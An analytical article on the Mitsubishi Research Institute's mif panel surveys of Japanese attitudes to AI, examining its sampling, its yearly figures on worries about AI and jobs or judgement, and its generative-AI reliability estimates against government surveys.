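# Mitsubishi Research Institute surveys of Japanese public attitudes toward AI

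## How the mif panel surveys 30,000 people each year

The Mitsubishi Research Institute (MRI) is a think tank and consultancy in Tokyo. Every June since 2011, it has surveyed 30,000 internet users across Japan about how they live, what they buy and what they think, using a questionnaire of at least 2,000 items. Since 2019, the questionnaire has included items on two worries about artificial intelligence (AI). MRI uses the name mif (Market Intelligence and Forecast) for both the panel of respondents and the software it sells for analysing their answers. Mitsubishi UFJ Research and Consulting and Nomura Research Institute are separate organisations that run their own surveys.

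MRI's customers include companies and government bodies. The health ministry pays it to run trials of labour-saving technology in care homes, according to the ministry's *提案募集要領* (call for proposals). It also surveyed young adults and parents for the Tokyo Metropolitan Government, which published the results as *若年層及び子育て世代を対象とした意識調査* (2025). In August 2024, MRI's *生成AIで自由記述式アンケートを自動分析* (2024) announced a method that uses generative AI (AI that produces text or images on request) to sort and summarise free-text survey answers in under a tenth of the time a person needs. MRI applied for a patent on the method. Three weeks later, it published *信頼ある生成AIの利活用に向けて* (2024), a set of policy proposals that put the value of making generative AI reliable at about 21 trillion yen. MRI therefore measures public attitudes to a technology that it works with commercially and wants Japan to use more, which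 doesn't make its figures wrong but is a reason to examine how it gets them.

### Who answers

MRI runs three mif surveys with mostly the same questions. The main one, the Basic Survey, covers 30,000 people aged 20 to 69. *サービス紹介資料*, MRI's guide for prospective customers, also lists a senior survey (ages 50 to 89, since 2012, at least 15,000 people) and a teen survey (ages 16 to 19, since 2020, at least 1,800). Most of the senior survey's respondents are also in the Basic Survey, because since 2021 MRI has combined the Basic Survey's respondents in their 50s and 60s with 4,000 people aged 70 and over.

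MRI fills the Basic Survey by quota. It sets a target number of respondents for each group, based on the makeup of the population and the share of people who use the internet, and collects answers until it reaches those targets. Mitsubishi Research Institute (2026), a more detailed brochure, gives the 2025 counts for 80 cells, divided by sex, ten-year age band and region. The largest cell held 1,412 men in their 50s in Kanto, the region around Tokyo, and the smallest held 53 women in their 20s on the island of Shikoku.

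MRI compares the sample with official statistics to show that it resembles the country's population. In 2025, each sex and age group's share of the sample was within about one percentage point of its share of the resident register, the municipal record of who lives where. The only visible gap is among people in their 60s. Men of that age make up 9% of the sample and 10% of the register, and the figures for women are the same. A quota that allows for internet use would produce such a gap, since older people go online less.

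The sample's match with the population on age and sex is weak evidence that it is representative, because MRI sets quotas for both. Occupation is a better test, and the panel does fairly well on it. Regular employees made up 58% of working people in both the 2020 sample and the 2020 census, and the share of part-time and casual workers differed by only two percentage points. But neither comparison covers how comfortable people are with new technology, which is the trait that matters most for questions about AI.

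Each June, MRI gives priority to people who answered the year before, who make up 30 to 40% of the new sample. It can't keep everyone because people leave the sample's age range after 69, new 20-year-olds have to be added, and the sample has to keep matching the population. Neither the guide nor the brochure includes a response rate or a description of how new respondents join.

Because respondents only partly overlap from year to year, a change in a percentage may come partly from people changing their minds and partly from a change in who answered. The mif software has a setting that limits a comparison to the same people, but MRI left it off for its own table of worries from 2011 to 2024. By contrast, the Cabinet Office's yearly web survey of life satisfaction has followed a continuing panel since its third round and now has up to seven rounds of answers. That survey had about 10,000 respondents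 in February and March 2026 and included questions on AI services.

### A week of questions

The questionnaire is too long to answer in one sitting, so MRI splits it into blocks of 20 to 30 minutes and gives respondents about a week to finish. The number of items grew from about 2,000 in 2011 to just under 3,000 in 2025. This total includes variables MRI derives afterwards, such as household type, as well as the questions respondents read. Around 2,000 items concern 19 areas of daily life, from food and drink to banking. Others cover income, savings, personality, values and loneliness. Respondents also report what they do in each half hour of the day in a supplementary survey.

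That breadth is the survey's selling point. Without asking new questions, a subscriber can look at the income, trusted media and personality scores of everyone who ticked a worry about AI.

Bored respondents may answer carelessly. MRI says it removes bad respondents and answers given with minimal effort, but its guide does not include the rules or the number of people removed. Another Tokyo think tank, the Nippon Institute for Research Advancement (NIRA), checked for inattention in its 2023 survey, *第1回政治・経済・社会に関する意識調査*, with an item that told respondents to choose option 4. Of 2,000 people, 1,805 did so, and NIRA excluded the rest, nearly one in ten. If MRI's cleaning misses people like that, its percentages for specific worries are probably too low, because the quickest way through a long list is to tick one or two boxes, or the one for "nothing in particular".

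### Where AI comes in

The AI items with the longest record sit in question 4-04. In English it reads roughly: "What worries you about the future of Japanese society? Choose all that apply." In 2024 the list ran to 29 worries, plus "other" and "nothing in particular". Two of the 29 concern AI:

- AI and robots will take people's jobs.
- Advances in technology, AI among them, will weaken people's own ability to judge and decide.

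The question lets respondents tick more than one worry from a list that includes AI, pensions, earthquakes, epidemics and the weak yen. A tick shows that a respondent counts AI among their worries for the country, but not how worried they are. Respondents who leave AI blank may be relaxed about it, may have had more pressing worries to tick, or may have stopped reading the list.

MRI also changes the list, adding cyberattacks in 2015, North Korean missiles in 2017, the AI items in 2019 and the weak yen in 2024. In its tables, 0.0% means that an item was not yet on the list that year or had already been removed, but it is easy to misread as meaning that no one was concerned about it.

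Question 4-04 is in a group of 107 items on society, the economy and technology. The group also covers hopes and fears about advanced technology and awareness of new terms. The terms MRI tabulated for 2020 to 2023 included 5G, blockchain, the metaverse and brain-machine interfaces, but not AI. Another 45 items near the end of the questionnaire cover the use of new services, and questions about consumer AI tools would fit there.

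Clients can also pay MRI 500,000 yen to put a question of their own to the whole sample in the June survey, provided the order arrives by early May.

### Add-on surveys and who sees the data

MRI runs add-on surveys to cover anything the yearly questionnaire leaves out. A client picks respondents by their existing answers, such as health-conscious people in their 30s and 40s, asks them new questions, and analyses the new answers together with the old ones. Twenty questions to 500 people cost 334,000 yen before tax.

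The Cabinet Office has used a separate mif survey of this sort, *Society 5.0 認知度調査*, to measure awareness of "Society 5.0", the government's name for the data-driven society it wants to build. Over three days in October 2021, 3,500 people aged 16 to 89 said how well they knew the term. Of these, 23.2% had at least heard of it, whether they could explain it or had no idea what it meant. The share ranged from 41.2% among men in their 20s to 9.6% among women in their 60s.

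That survey set equal quotas for seven age groups, each half men and half women. People aged 16 to 19 therefore had the same weight as those aged 70 to 89. Younger men knew the term best, so without reweighting, the 23.2% probably overstates national awareness. Figures attributed to mif can therefore come from a sample quite different from the 30,000.

Subscribers receive the results of the June survey in September. One year's data from the Basic Survey costs 500,000 yen, and access to every year since 2011 costs 800,000. Mitsubishi Research Institute (MRI) raised those prices from 300,000 and 500,000 yen in April 2025. Universities can negotiate their own terms. People without a subscription can't recompute mif percentages, and depend on what MRI publishes in press releases and brochures, or on the books and government white papers that quote mif. In *第3回政治・経済・社会に関する意識調査* (2025), the report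 on its 2025 survey of 1,552 people, NIRA promised to put the raw data on its website, which would let anyone check its percentages for free.

### What 30,000 people can and cannot tell

MRI describes its panel as a miniature of Japan. That is a fair description of its age, sex and regional makeup, within the age limits, but it is an assumption that the panel's opinions also match the country's. The size of the sample does little to support that assumption.

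Compare the government's Consumer Confidence Survey. The Cabinet Office's *調査計画* (survey plan) sets out how it picks 8,400 households from some 54 million: officials allocate survey districts to each prefecture by its number of households, choose municipalities, draw districts at random and then select households inside them. The households do not volunteer for the list. With a random draw, statisticians can work out how far a result is likely to stray from the truth by luck alone. In the simplest case the 95% margin is

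1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the share giving an answer and n the number of people. (A draw in stages, like the government's, needs a somewhat wider margin.)

That formula gives mif's 30,000 respondents a margin of 0.4 points for an answer that 16% of people choose, which is about the share who worry about jobs. For the 53 young women in Shikoku, the margin is about 10 points. The large sample lets MRI split its respondents by age, sex and region and still have a usable number of people in most of the groups.

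But the formula assumes a random sample, which mif doesn't have. Its respondents agreed to take web surveys and then to spend a week on a very long one. If such people think differently about AI from others of the same age and sex, the result is off by that difference, and surveying 300,000 of them wouldn't reduce the error. The significance tests built into the mif software don't help because, like the formula, they account only for chance.

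The clearest gap is people who are offline. *How People Deal with the Advancement of Digitalization* (Kobayashi and Murata, 2025), a report from the research institute of the public broadcaster NHK, found that about 80% of respondents in Japan used the internet. If the other 20% differed from internet users by 10 points on a question about AI, a survey of internet users alone would miss the national figure by 2 points, five times the margin above. The error should be smaller for the Basic Survey, since it stops at age 69 and most people who never go online are older than that. But its headline figures leave out everyone aged 70 and over, who are a large share of Japan's population.

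In the Tokyo survey, a web survey of 10,000 residents aged 18 to 49, MRI could not find enough men under 30 to meet its target. The Basic Survey had no such shortage in 2025, when men in their 20s made up 8.9% of the sample, close to their share of the population. Filling the quota doesn't show whether the young men who answered are typical of those who didn't.

Researchers usually correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting it, so that under-represented groups count for more. In a 2025 survey about the Osaka Expo, MRI interviewed 600 people in each of five areas, then scaled the Tokyo area up to 949 and the Nagoya area down to 270 to match the population. The Basic Survey needs less weighting because its quotas already follow the population closely. Weighting can only correct for traits measured in both the sample and the country. Making 60-year-olds count for more, for example, doesn't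 correct for the fact that the sample only includes 60-year-olds who fill in web surveys.

A better check is to ask the same questions in a web survey and in a survey of a random sample. NIRA did this in 2024, leaving paper questionnaires for the random sample to fill in. Taniguchi, Inoue and Takenaka describe the two surveys in *NIRA基本調査の概要とサンプルの特性*. They weighted the answers and dealt with careless respondents before comparing 2023 with 2024. The mif survey is web-only, so its data alone cannot be used to measure how far its respondents differ from a random sample.

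The panel probably overstates AI use, because people who volunteer for web surveys are more likely than the general population to have tried a chatbot. It could overstate or understate worry about AI, since familiarity might calm people or give them more to worry about. Comparisons over time are more reliable than the levels in any one year, because a panel with the same bias every June can still show a rise or fall. But the bias may have changed, since internet users were a narrower section of Japan's population in 2011 than in 2025.

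## Worries about AI in the annual survey since 2019

The share of MRI's respondents who worry that AI will take people's jobs fell from 18.5% in June 2019, when the survey first listed this worry, to 14% in June 2025. But it rose by three points in 2023, in the first survey after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The share with the other AI worry, that technology will weaken people's own judgement, started lower, rose more in 2023 and was still above its 2019 level in 2024.

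Both series come from question 4-04, a list on which respondents tick their worries about Japan's future. Mitsubishi Research Institute includes the yearly results in its April 2026 brochure. Adding up the percentages for every worry gives the average number of ticks per person, which helps show whether worry about AI fell on its own or along with the other worries.

| June | Worries on the list | AI and robots take people's jobs | AI and other technology weaken one's own judgement | Average ticks per person |
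|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 25 | 18.5% | 13.4% | 5.7 |
| 2020 | 25 | 17.8% | 12.8% | 6.1 |
| 2021 | 25 | 16.2% | 11.8% | 5.8 |
| 2022 | 27 | 14.3% | 10.8% | 6.4 |
| 2023 | 27 | 17.5% | 15.5% | 6.1 |
| 2024 | 29 | 15.6% | 14.5% | 6.5 |
| 2025 | – | 14% | – | – |

The 2025 figure comes from a chart that includes the item on jobs but not the one on judgement. MRI rounded the figure to a whole number, so the true value could be anywhere from 13.5% to 14.5%. The brochure predates the June 2026 survey.

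From 2019 to 2024, an average of about 17% of respondents ticked the worry about jobs. MRI's table also has a row that pools every year since 2011, but its figure of 7.1% is misleading because it counts the eight years before the item existed as years in which nobody ticked it.

Neither AI worry is near the top of the list. In 2024, 49.7% of respondents worried about what ageing will do to public finances, 47.2% about the weak yen and 36.5% about a shortage of workers. The worry about jobs ranked 21st of 29, just behind epidemics (15.9%), and the worry about judgement ranked 23rd. Among digital dangers, AI ranked below cyberattacks and leaks of personal data, which 26.0% ticked.

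MRI has used the question mainly to discuss topics other than AI. Yoko Takeda, the head of its think tank division, presented the results at a Cabinet Office forum in October 2024, in slides titled *国民の将来不安解消に向けて* (Towards relieving the public's worries about the future). Public finances had been the top worry for 14 years running, and Takeda used this to argue for social security reform. None of the five worries labelled on the chart was about AI.

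### The fall before 2023

The pandemic doesn't explain much of the early decline in worry about AI. In June 2020, 45.4% of respondents said they worried about epidemics, up from 11.9% a year earlier. The share worried about lasting unemployment rose from 24.1% to 40.1%, yet slightly fewer respondents than before worried about AI taking jobs. Leaving out epidemics and unemployment, the remaining worries were selected about 3% less often that year, and the two AI worries about 4% less often.

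Worry about jobs then fell faster. The list of worries did not change in 2021, and respondents made 4% fewer selections overall, but selections of the worry about jobs fell by 9% and those of the worry about judgement by 8%.

The next year's comparison is harder to interpret because MRI changed the list. In June 2022, four months after Russia invaded Ukraine, the list had two new items, on armed conflict with neighbouring countries (23.0%) and on confrontation between democracies and Russia and China (42.2%). MRI also added international conflict to the wording of an item on food and resource prices, and the share choosing it rose from 13.7% to 22.8%. Adding items like these can lead people to tick fewer of the old ones, since few people go through a long list and tick everything that bothers them a little.

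In 2022, the 24 worries that stayed on the list received 4% fewer ticks in total. At that rate, the jobs worry would have fallen to 15.6%, but it fell to 14.3%, so competition from the new items accounts for perhaps a third of that year's fall.

The rest looks like a real loss of interest in AI. Perhaps the late-2010s predictions of mass job losses had become less convincing, since no such losses had happened by 2022. People still worried about technology in general. The share who worried about the quality of life of people who can't use the internet rose from 16.5% in 2019 to 20.4% in 2021, while much of daily life moved online.

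### The jump in 2023

The 2022 and 2023 results are the most directly comparable in the series because the list had the same 27 worries in both years. Twenty of them became less common. The three largest rises were in worry about crime and social unrest (7.8 points), the judgement worry (4.7) and the jobs worry (3.2).

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, is the most likely cause of the 2023 rise in both worries. The jobs worry had always been well ahead before then, but the judgement worry grew more, by over two fifths against just over one fifth for jobs. This fits the arrival of a chatbot that drafts letters or gives advice, which threatens the habit of thinking for oneself more directly than the factory robots people may have had in mind in 2019. But MRI doesn't ask why people choose a particular worry, and a yearly survey can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of anything else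 that happened in those twelve months. Even after the rise, the jobs worry, at 17.5%, was still below its level in 2019, before most people had used a chatbot.

Could the jump be chance? A change between two years has a wider margin than the 0.4 points for a single year, because luck can affect both figures. For two random samples, the 95% margin is:

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) / n + p₂(1 − p₂) / n).

With 30,000 respondents in each survey, the margin of error for the difference between 14.3% and 17.5% is 0.6 points. The rise of 3.2 points is more than five times that, so it is not sampling noise. The dip of 0.7 points between 2019 and 2020 is barely larger than the margin of error, so there is little point in trying to explain it.

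The mif samples partly overlap, and people who ticked a worry once are probably more likely to tick it again, so estimates of the change between years are a little more precise than the formula implies. Possible changes in the kind of people who answer are a bigger source of uncertainty, which no formula covers.

If nobody changed their mind between 2022 and 2023, the whole rise in worry about AI and jobs came from new respondents. They make up 60 to 70% of the sample, so the share who worry would have to be about five percentage points higher among them than among the people they replaced. That is a large difference for one year, especially as most other worries became less common. It is not impossible, and comparing only repeat respondents would test it.

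Careless answering is harder to rule out. An article in the July 2025 bulletin of Central Research Services, a Japanese survey organisation, compares a random-sample survey with an opt-in internet survey on two signs of carelessness: choosing the middle option and giving the same answer to item after item. Neither sign can appear in a tick list, so a respondent who ticks two boxes and moves on looks the same as one who has two worries.

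### The decline since 2023

MRI changed the list again in 2024, adding the shortage of workers and the weak yen. These two items received 84 ticks per 100 respondents, but the total rose by only 48, so the 27 older worries together must have lost about 35, or 6% of their previous total.

The judgement worry also fell by 6%, from 15.5% to 14.5%. The longer list could account for the whole fall, so it is not evidence that people had become less worried about this.

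The jobs worry fell by 11%, nearly twice as much. One possible reason is the new item on labour shortages, which more than twice as many people ticked as the jobs item. Respondents who have just thought about Japan running out of workers may find it odd to worry about machines taking the work, although a country can be short of carers and still have too many clerks. The yearly table can't show whether the new item reduced the number of people ticking the jobs item, but the full data could, by showing whether people who ticked the shortage were less likely to tick the jobs item.

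In 2025, the share of people worried about the weak yen fell from 47% to 36%, which should have left more room for other worries. The share worried about AI taking jobs still fell, by between 1.1 and 2.1 points allowing for rounding, which is more than chance would produce in a random sample. This is better evidence than the 2024 figure that the worry was fading, whether because people had got used to AI or because the job losses still hadn't come. However, the 2025 figure dates from June, and AI has advanced a great deal since then.

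### What a tick measures

Direct questions about AI and work produce much higher figures. In slides on the labour ministry's website, Mitsubishi Research Institute reported a mif survey from April 2017 that included 1,260 workers in their 20s and 30s. Of these, 841, or two thirds, expected the spread of AI or robots to affect their own job in some way. Two years later, 18.5% of the Basic Survey's respondents selected the worry about jobs.

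The two figures are compatible. The workers in 2017 were young, and an effect on one's job may be welcome, such as less paperwork. The 2019 item is narrower because it covers only jobs being taken, and respondents had to pick it from a list of threats to the whole country.

The think tank NIRA's 2023 survey offers a closer comparison. Atsushi Inoue used it in *技術革新と政策需要との関連性* (2023) and found that 46% of people feared losing work to technological change. In MRI's survey of the same year, 17.5% ticked jobs as a worry. NIRA's figure covers technology in general and the samples differ, but neither seems enough to explain a gap of almost 30 points. Most of the gap probably comes from the difference in question format.

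Inoue also found that people with this fear were more in favour of redistributing income and expanding public help with employment and living costs, and tended to hold more populist attitudes. If MRI's question misses many of them, it understates a worry that appears to have some bearing on politics.

The 15.6% figure is best read as the share of respondents who include AI and jobs among their worries about Japan's future. Respondents select six or seven worries on average, and most people choose pensions, prices and earthquakes instead.

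Two of the items are also worded too broadly to measure worries about AI alone. The jobs item covers both AI and robots, so it counts people thinking of warehouse machinery together with people thinking of ChatGPT. The judgement item is about technological progress "including AI", so someone who thinks smartphones have weakened people's judgement could reasonably tick it.

Some respondents tick both the jobs worry and the judgement worry, so adding the two percentages would count them twice. In 2024, the share who ticked at least one would be 15.6% if everyone with the judgement worry also had the jobs worry, and 30.1% if nobody had both. Between 70% and 84% therefore ticked neither, but they may still distrust AI.

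The list also leaves out most of what people might fear from AI. Tetsushi Tanibe's *人工知能の開発・利用に関するリスク認知調査* (2026), a study of how the Japanese public sees the risks of AI, found that the most common concern was that AI would create unforeseen risks. MRI's list has no similar item. The closest, which only 6.9% of respondents chose in 2024, is about rules failing to keep up with scientific progress, and it gives genetic modification as its example.

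Tanibe's respondents also worried about leaks of the data that companies collect to train AI, and rather less about the training itself. In MRI's survey, someone worried about such leaks would probably tick the item on cyberattacks and data leaks, which is not counted as a worry about AI.

Respondents in the same study could approve of AI and still worry about it. More people thought the advance of AI had mainly pluses than mainly minuses, but they still saw risks in it. People who felt that AI was close to their own lives were more willing to let their data be used. Familiarity may calm people, but it is equally possible that people who are relaxed about their data take up AI sooner.

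### Hopes, age and sex

Question 4-04 is only about worries, so it can't show whether people expect AI to do more good than harm. The question on hopes and fears about advanced technology comes closer, but MRI's brochure includes no results from it.

The yearly table of worries also does not divide the AI answers by age or sex, although the sample is large enough to compare these groups. If around 15% of people tick an item, a difference of more than 0.8 percentage points between the roughly 15,000 men and 15,000 women would be statistically significant in a random sample. Between men in their 20s and men in their 60s, about 2,700 of each, the difference would need to exceed 1.9 points. An average of 15.6% could hide a large difference between people near retirement, who may feel that they will stop working before AI can replace them, and people with forty years of work ahead of them.

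## Use of generative AI and trust in it

In June 2024, MRI surveyed about 10,000 workers on their use of generative AI, which the yearly list of worries doesn't measure. More than half wanted to use it in their work, but only 14.6% were using it. More than 60% had concerns about its reliability, MRI's term for qualities such as accuracy, safety, security and accountability. MRI published the results that August, in the proposals that contain its 21 trillion yen estimate.

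The respondents worked in manufacturing, information and communications, wholesale and retail, health and welfare, or education. This excludes industries such as finance, construction and transport, so 14.6% isn't a rate for all Japanese workers. It also isn't a rate for the general public, which includes students, homemakers and pensioners. MRI didn't say in its press release how it found the respondents or whether any came from the mif panel.

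### Wanting to use AI and using it

At least seven in ten of the workers who wanted to use generative AI at work weren't doing so. MRI said the main obstacles were that employers had not made the necessary arrangements and that workers worried about reliability. It expected more employers to introduce internal rules and support over time, which would leave reliability as the biggest hurdle.

The first obstacle is plausible, because employees usually can't put customer data into a chatbot without their employer's permission. But saying in a survey that you want to use something takes no effort, so some of that "more than half" would probably not have used AI even with permission.

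The second obstacle is harder to judge because MRI used a multiple-answer question with several items on reliability, and its 60% presumably counts everyone who ticked at least one. Four items could produce that total even if only 21% of people ticked each, provided the ticks were independent. The 60% therefore doesn't mean that most workers doubted AI's accuracy.

Concerns about AI don't necessarily stop people from using it. More than 50% of workers wanted to use it and more than 60% had concerns, so at least one in ten must have been in both groups, and probably many more were. A better test would be to compare how much workers with and without concerns use AI at companies that allow it, but MRI's press release doesn't include that comparison.

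If all 10,000 people answered both questions, at least three quarters of those with concerns did not use generative AI at work. Some may have tried it and given up after it made mistakes. But others were probably going by its reputation, and they might still distrust it after the faults that caused their doubts are fixed.

Miho Tanabe (2025), in *生成AIの進化と企業に求められる対応*, a report from the Daiwa Institute of Research, gives a different explanation for low use in Japan. Tanabe finds that people mainly don't know how to use generative AI or see no need for it in their lives. This explanation covers the country as a whole, so it doesn't contradict MRI's results for workers, who may have more obvious uses for AI. But MRI's question on concerns could easily miss people who see no use for AI, because they may have no particular concern about it.

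### What the 21 trillion yen covers

MRI built its own model to estimate how much more the five industries would produce if workers could rely on generative AI. It reports the increase as added value, roughly what businesses produce minus what they buy from others, and treats this as equivalent to the gain in productivity. MRI lists the June 2024 survey as the source for its chart of the results, so the model evidently used workers' answers. The press release does not include the equations, the productivity gain assumed for each user or a date by which Japan would see the increase.

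MRI says in the text that the 21 trillion yen gain depends on both reliability and employers making better arrangements for AI use, although MRI's headline attributes the whole gain to reliability. MRI gives a separate figure only for accuracy, about 6 trillion yen. Reliability could therefore account for anywhere from about 6 trillion to nearly the full 21 trillion, depending on how much of the rest comes from workplace arrangements.

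A rough calculation, much simpler than MRI's model, helps to show what the total requires:

V = Y × (u₁ − u₀) × g

Here V is the gain, Y is what the five industries produce now, u₀ and u₁ are the shares of workers using AI before and after, and g is the average rise in a new user's output. The five industries produce about 300 trillion yen, roughly half of Japan's GDP. If use rose from 14.6% to 50%, each new user would have to produce about 20% more for the gain to reach 21 trillion yen. If use rose only half as much, each would have to produce 40% more.

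These percentages apply to everything a worker does, including tasks that AI can't help with. A rise of 20% might be realistic for a programmer, but it seems high for a shop assistant or a care worker. MRI's model may also count gains among people who already use AI, in which case the estimate would require smaller gains from new users. Even so, the estimate depends heavily on people doing what they said they wanted to do.

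The time saved must also produce something that counts as added value. MRI's case rests partly on Japan's labour shortage, and a factory that can't hire enough people may well use the spare hours to produce more. Hospitals and care homes are different because the government sets most of their fees. If AI saves a nurse an hour of paperwork, patients may get better care without the hospital earning any more.

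More recent evidence suggests that this last step is difficult. PwC Japan's *生成AIに関する実態調査2026 春 6カ国比較* (2026) surveyed managers in Japan and five other countries who had some involvement in introducing generative AI and worked at organisations with sales of at least 50 billion yen. It found that use was spreading but companies still had trouble getting results. クラウド Watch's *日本の生成AI活用、9割普及も効果は足踏み* (2026), a news report on the survey, put adoption in Japan at about 90% and said the benefits had stalled. That 90% applies to large organisations and to managers who work on AI, so it isn't comparable with MRI's 14.6%. But if companies like these struggle to get results, higher use alone is unlikely to produce MRI's 21 trillion.

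### Why accuracy matters for delegation

MRI singles out accuracy because it could change how people use AI. MRI concluded that better accuracy would probably move workers from a lower level of use, where they use AI for rough work or to try out ideas, to a higher level, where they hand a task over to AI and only supervise.

The reason is partly the time that checking takes. Suppose a person needs t minutes to do a task alone and c minutes to check AI's attempt, and has to redo a share p of the attempts from scratch. Using AI saves time on average if

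c + p × t < t.

In a made-up example, a report takes an hour to write by hand, and an AI draft takes 20 minutes to check. If three in ten drafts are unusable and the report must then be written by hand, the average time is 20 + 18 = 38 minutes, a saving of 22. If only one in ten is unusable, the average falls to 26 minutes. If the drafts are also good enough for a five-minute spot check, it falls to 11. In this example, lighter checking, which is what delegation means in practice, saves 15 minutes, while the drop in unusable drafts saves 12.

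The sum leaves out mistakes that the checker misses. These matter much more in a patient's medication record than in a draft memo, so the accuracy needed for delegation depends on the job. People who only supervise may also lose the skill to notice mistakes, which is close to the concern about weakened judgement in the mif survey.

The survey is also limited because it asked workers in 2024 how they expected to use a more accurate AI, when few of them had one to try. By May 2025, Tanabe reported that the latest models had outperformed specialists, although many people in Japan still felt that AI fell short of their expectations. In 2026, PwC Japan described a shift towards AI agents that handle internal work and customer contact on their own. This is close to MRI's higher level of use, so the move towards delegation that MRI predicted seems to have begun. Better accuracy is probably one cause,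 but the agents can also do work that the chatbots of 2024 could not.

### MRI's recommendations

MRI made three recommendations:

- Use the large AI models built abroad, and make money from applications in Japanese industries.
- Develop Japanese AI that is highly reliable and uses little energy.
- Create conditions that encourage people to use generative AI appropriately.

MRI describes the first as becoming a profitable "tenant farmer", with Japanese companies earning a living from land that foreign companies own. The second draws on another proposal, about electricity, that MRI published the same day. In it, MRI estimated that total computing in Japan in 2040 could be 100,000 times its 2020 level or more, and recommended energy-saving AI and better chips to limit growth in power demand.

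The worker survey mainly supports the third recommendation, because it found that a lack of workplace arrangements was an obstacle. MRI also sells a service that addresses this obstacle by helping companies introduce generative AI, and had expanded it six weeks earlier. The other two recommendations are about industrial policy. Workers worried about wrong answers may not care which country a model comes from, although those worried about security might.

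MRI also wants a system for assessing the reliability of AI and making the results visible. This helps somewhat with people who judge AI by its reputation, since a more accurate model won't change their minds unless they know about it. AI service providers, the companies that use their services, and outside bodies such as certifiers would carry out the assessments.

Providers know most about their own systems but have an interest in a good result. A company that uses AI can test it on its own work, which matters because a model that summarises meetings well may still be poor at reading invoices. Certifiers are more independent, but their certificates could quickly go out of date as providers replace their models. Certification also costs money, and MRI asks that it not burden small companies too heavily.

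### Figures for the general public

MRI appears to have published almost nothing on how many people know about or use generative AI, and no breakdown by age and sex. MRI's mif survey would be well suited to measuring this, since it already tracks awareness of other new technologies. *生活者市場予測システム（mif）* (2026) reports that awareness of the metaverse, on the broader of two measures, rose from 64% in June 2022 to 80% in June 2023.

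MRI doesn't appear to have published any figures on generative AI from the June 2026 survey. It sometimes releases mif results by age, and could do so for AI if it has asked the questions. In November 2025, for example, it published early findings on public awareness of 30 social issues and reported that younger people showed less concern about them.

In February 2024, four months before MRI's worker survey, the information-policy foundation JIPDEC surveyed 1,449 people aged 18 to 79 online. JIPDEC's *デジタル社会における消費者意識調査2024* (2024) reported that 64.2% knew about generative AI but had never used it. At most 35.8% had therefore used it, or fewer if any respondents had never heard of it. People's impressions were mostly favourable, including "advanced" and "convenient". Like the workers in MRI's survey, many seem to have thought well of generative AI without using it.

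### Changes since 2024

Use has risen since then. The share of people in Japan who had ever used a generative AI service rose from 26.7% to 58.8% in one year, according to the 2026 White Paper on Information and Communications from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Older workers are catching up. *生成AI利用の世代差、1年で24ptから10ptに縮小 40代・50代が急伸* (久遠, 2026) reported a survey of 1,003 regular employees in which 63% of those in their 40s and 56% of those in their 50s used generative AI.

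MRI's own later figures come from companies. *日本企業のDX推進状況調査結果【2025年度詳細版】を公表* (2025) reports a January 2025 survey of staff who work on digital projects at firms with sales of at least 10 billion yen. Use of generative AI for business was 45.7%, up from 25.5% in the previous survey.

The 14.6% from June 2024 is therefore too old to describe Japanese workers now. It is less clear whether 60% still have concerns. Use may have grown because AI became more reliable, as MRI's argument would suggest, or because employers allowed it and people decided that an imperfect tool was still useful. In the second case, reliability was a smaller obstacle than MRI thought. Repeating the survey would help to separate the two explanations, but MRI doesn't appear to have published a repeat. In its May 2025 proposals for Japan in 2040, MRI went further than in 2024 and called for every worker to have AI as a partner.

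## Comparison with official surveys and use in AI policy

Government surveys provide the national figures on generative AI that MRI's publications lack. The largest set comes from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省, or MIC). For its 2026 white paper, MIC ran a web survey in January and February 2026 and found that 58.8% of respondents in Japan had used at least one generative AI service, up from 26.7% a year earlier and 9.1% the year before that.

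The rise is real, but it is smaller than it looks because MIC changed who it surveyed. The earlier surveys started at age 20. The new one added people aged 15 to 19, of whom 91.7% had used generative AI. According to MIC's note on method, the sample had 206 people in each of six age groups, so teenagers made up a sixth of it. Among respondents aged 20 and over, 52.2% had used generative AI, and the headline figure follows from that:

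(5 × 52.2 + 91.7) / 6 = 58.8

The like-for-like rise is therefore 25.5 points, not 32.1, and the new age group accounts for about a fifth of the apparent increase.

Equal age groups also give too much weight to teenagers, who make up roughly one in fifteen of Japan's 15- to 69-year-olds. Weighting them by that share would make the overall figure about 54%. Equal groups affect the result much less among adults. Weighting MIC's five adult groups by the age mix of mif's 2025 sample gives 51%, so about half of adults under 70 had used generative AI by early 2026. In MIC's survey, the figure was 75.6% in both the United States and Germany and 93.6% in China.

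MIC also asked people who had never used a text-generating service why not. In Japan, 42.4% said they had no need for one and 38.8% said they didn't know how to use one. Only 10.4% mentioned leaks, security or safety, and 6.5% mentioned quality. These answers from the general public fit Miho Tanabe's explanation of low use in Japan better than MRI's emphasis on reliability, which came from a survey of workers. They suggest that showing non-users what AI is for and how to use it would persuade more of them to start than making models more accurate would.

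### What users trust and worry about

Reliability seems to matter more to people who already use AI. For its *生成AI利用者の利用実態に関するアンケート結果* (2026), the Consumer Commission, a Cabinet Office body that advises on consumer protection, screened 30,001 people aged 10 and over and then questioned 1,442 users of generative AI in February 2026. Asked what would make them use it more, they most often chose more accurate results, followed by better safety. MRI reached a similar conclusion about workers.

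More than half of the users said they trusted generative AI. About 57% said it had improved their lives, and 1.5% said it had made them worse. Over 60% trusted AI to give clear answers, but fewer than half trusted it on privacy and security, neutrality or consistency.

Nearly 60% worried about false information, and similar shares worried about privacy and about weaker thinking and judgement. More than half trusted generative AI, so some users must both trust it and worry about it.

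The Commission also asked users what harm they had already experienced. Just under half reported none, but 23.2% said they relied on AI so much that they spent less time thinking for themselves. That share was 39.8% among teenage boys and 43.7% among teenage girls, compared with about 16% among users aged 70 and over. The question is a useful addition to mif's item on weakened judgement, which asks about Japan's future, because it asks about respondents' own lives, though it still relies on people noticing the change in themselves.

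The Commission questioned 103 people of each sex in each of seven age groups. People aged 70 and over therefore made up a seventh of its sample, which is almost certainly more than their share of real users. If the sample were weighted to match the ages of real users, the share who reported thinking less would probably be higher.

### Samples, questions and access to data

The Commission's survey of 30,001 people is separate from mif's survey of 30,000, though the similar numbers make them easy to confuse. The Commission screened people aged 10 and over during three days in February, and only the 1,442 users answered the main questions.

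| | mif Basic Survey | MIC survey | Consumer Commission survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest published AI figures | June 2025 | January–February 2026 | February 2026 |
| Respondents | 30,000 internet users aged 20–69 | 1,236 people aged 15–69 | 1,442 generative AI users aged 10 and over |
| Group sizes | Close to the population | Equal by age | Equal by age and sex |
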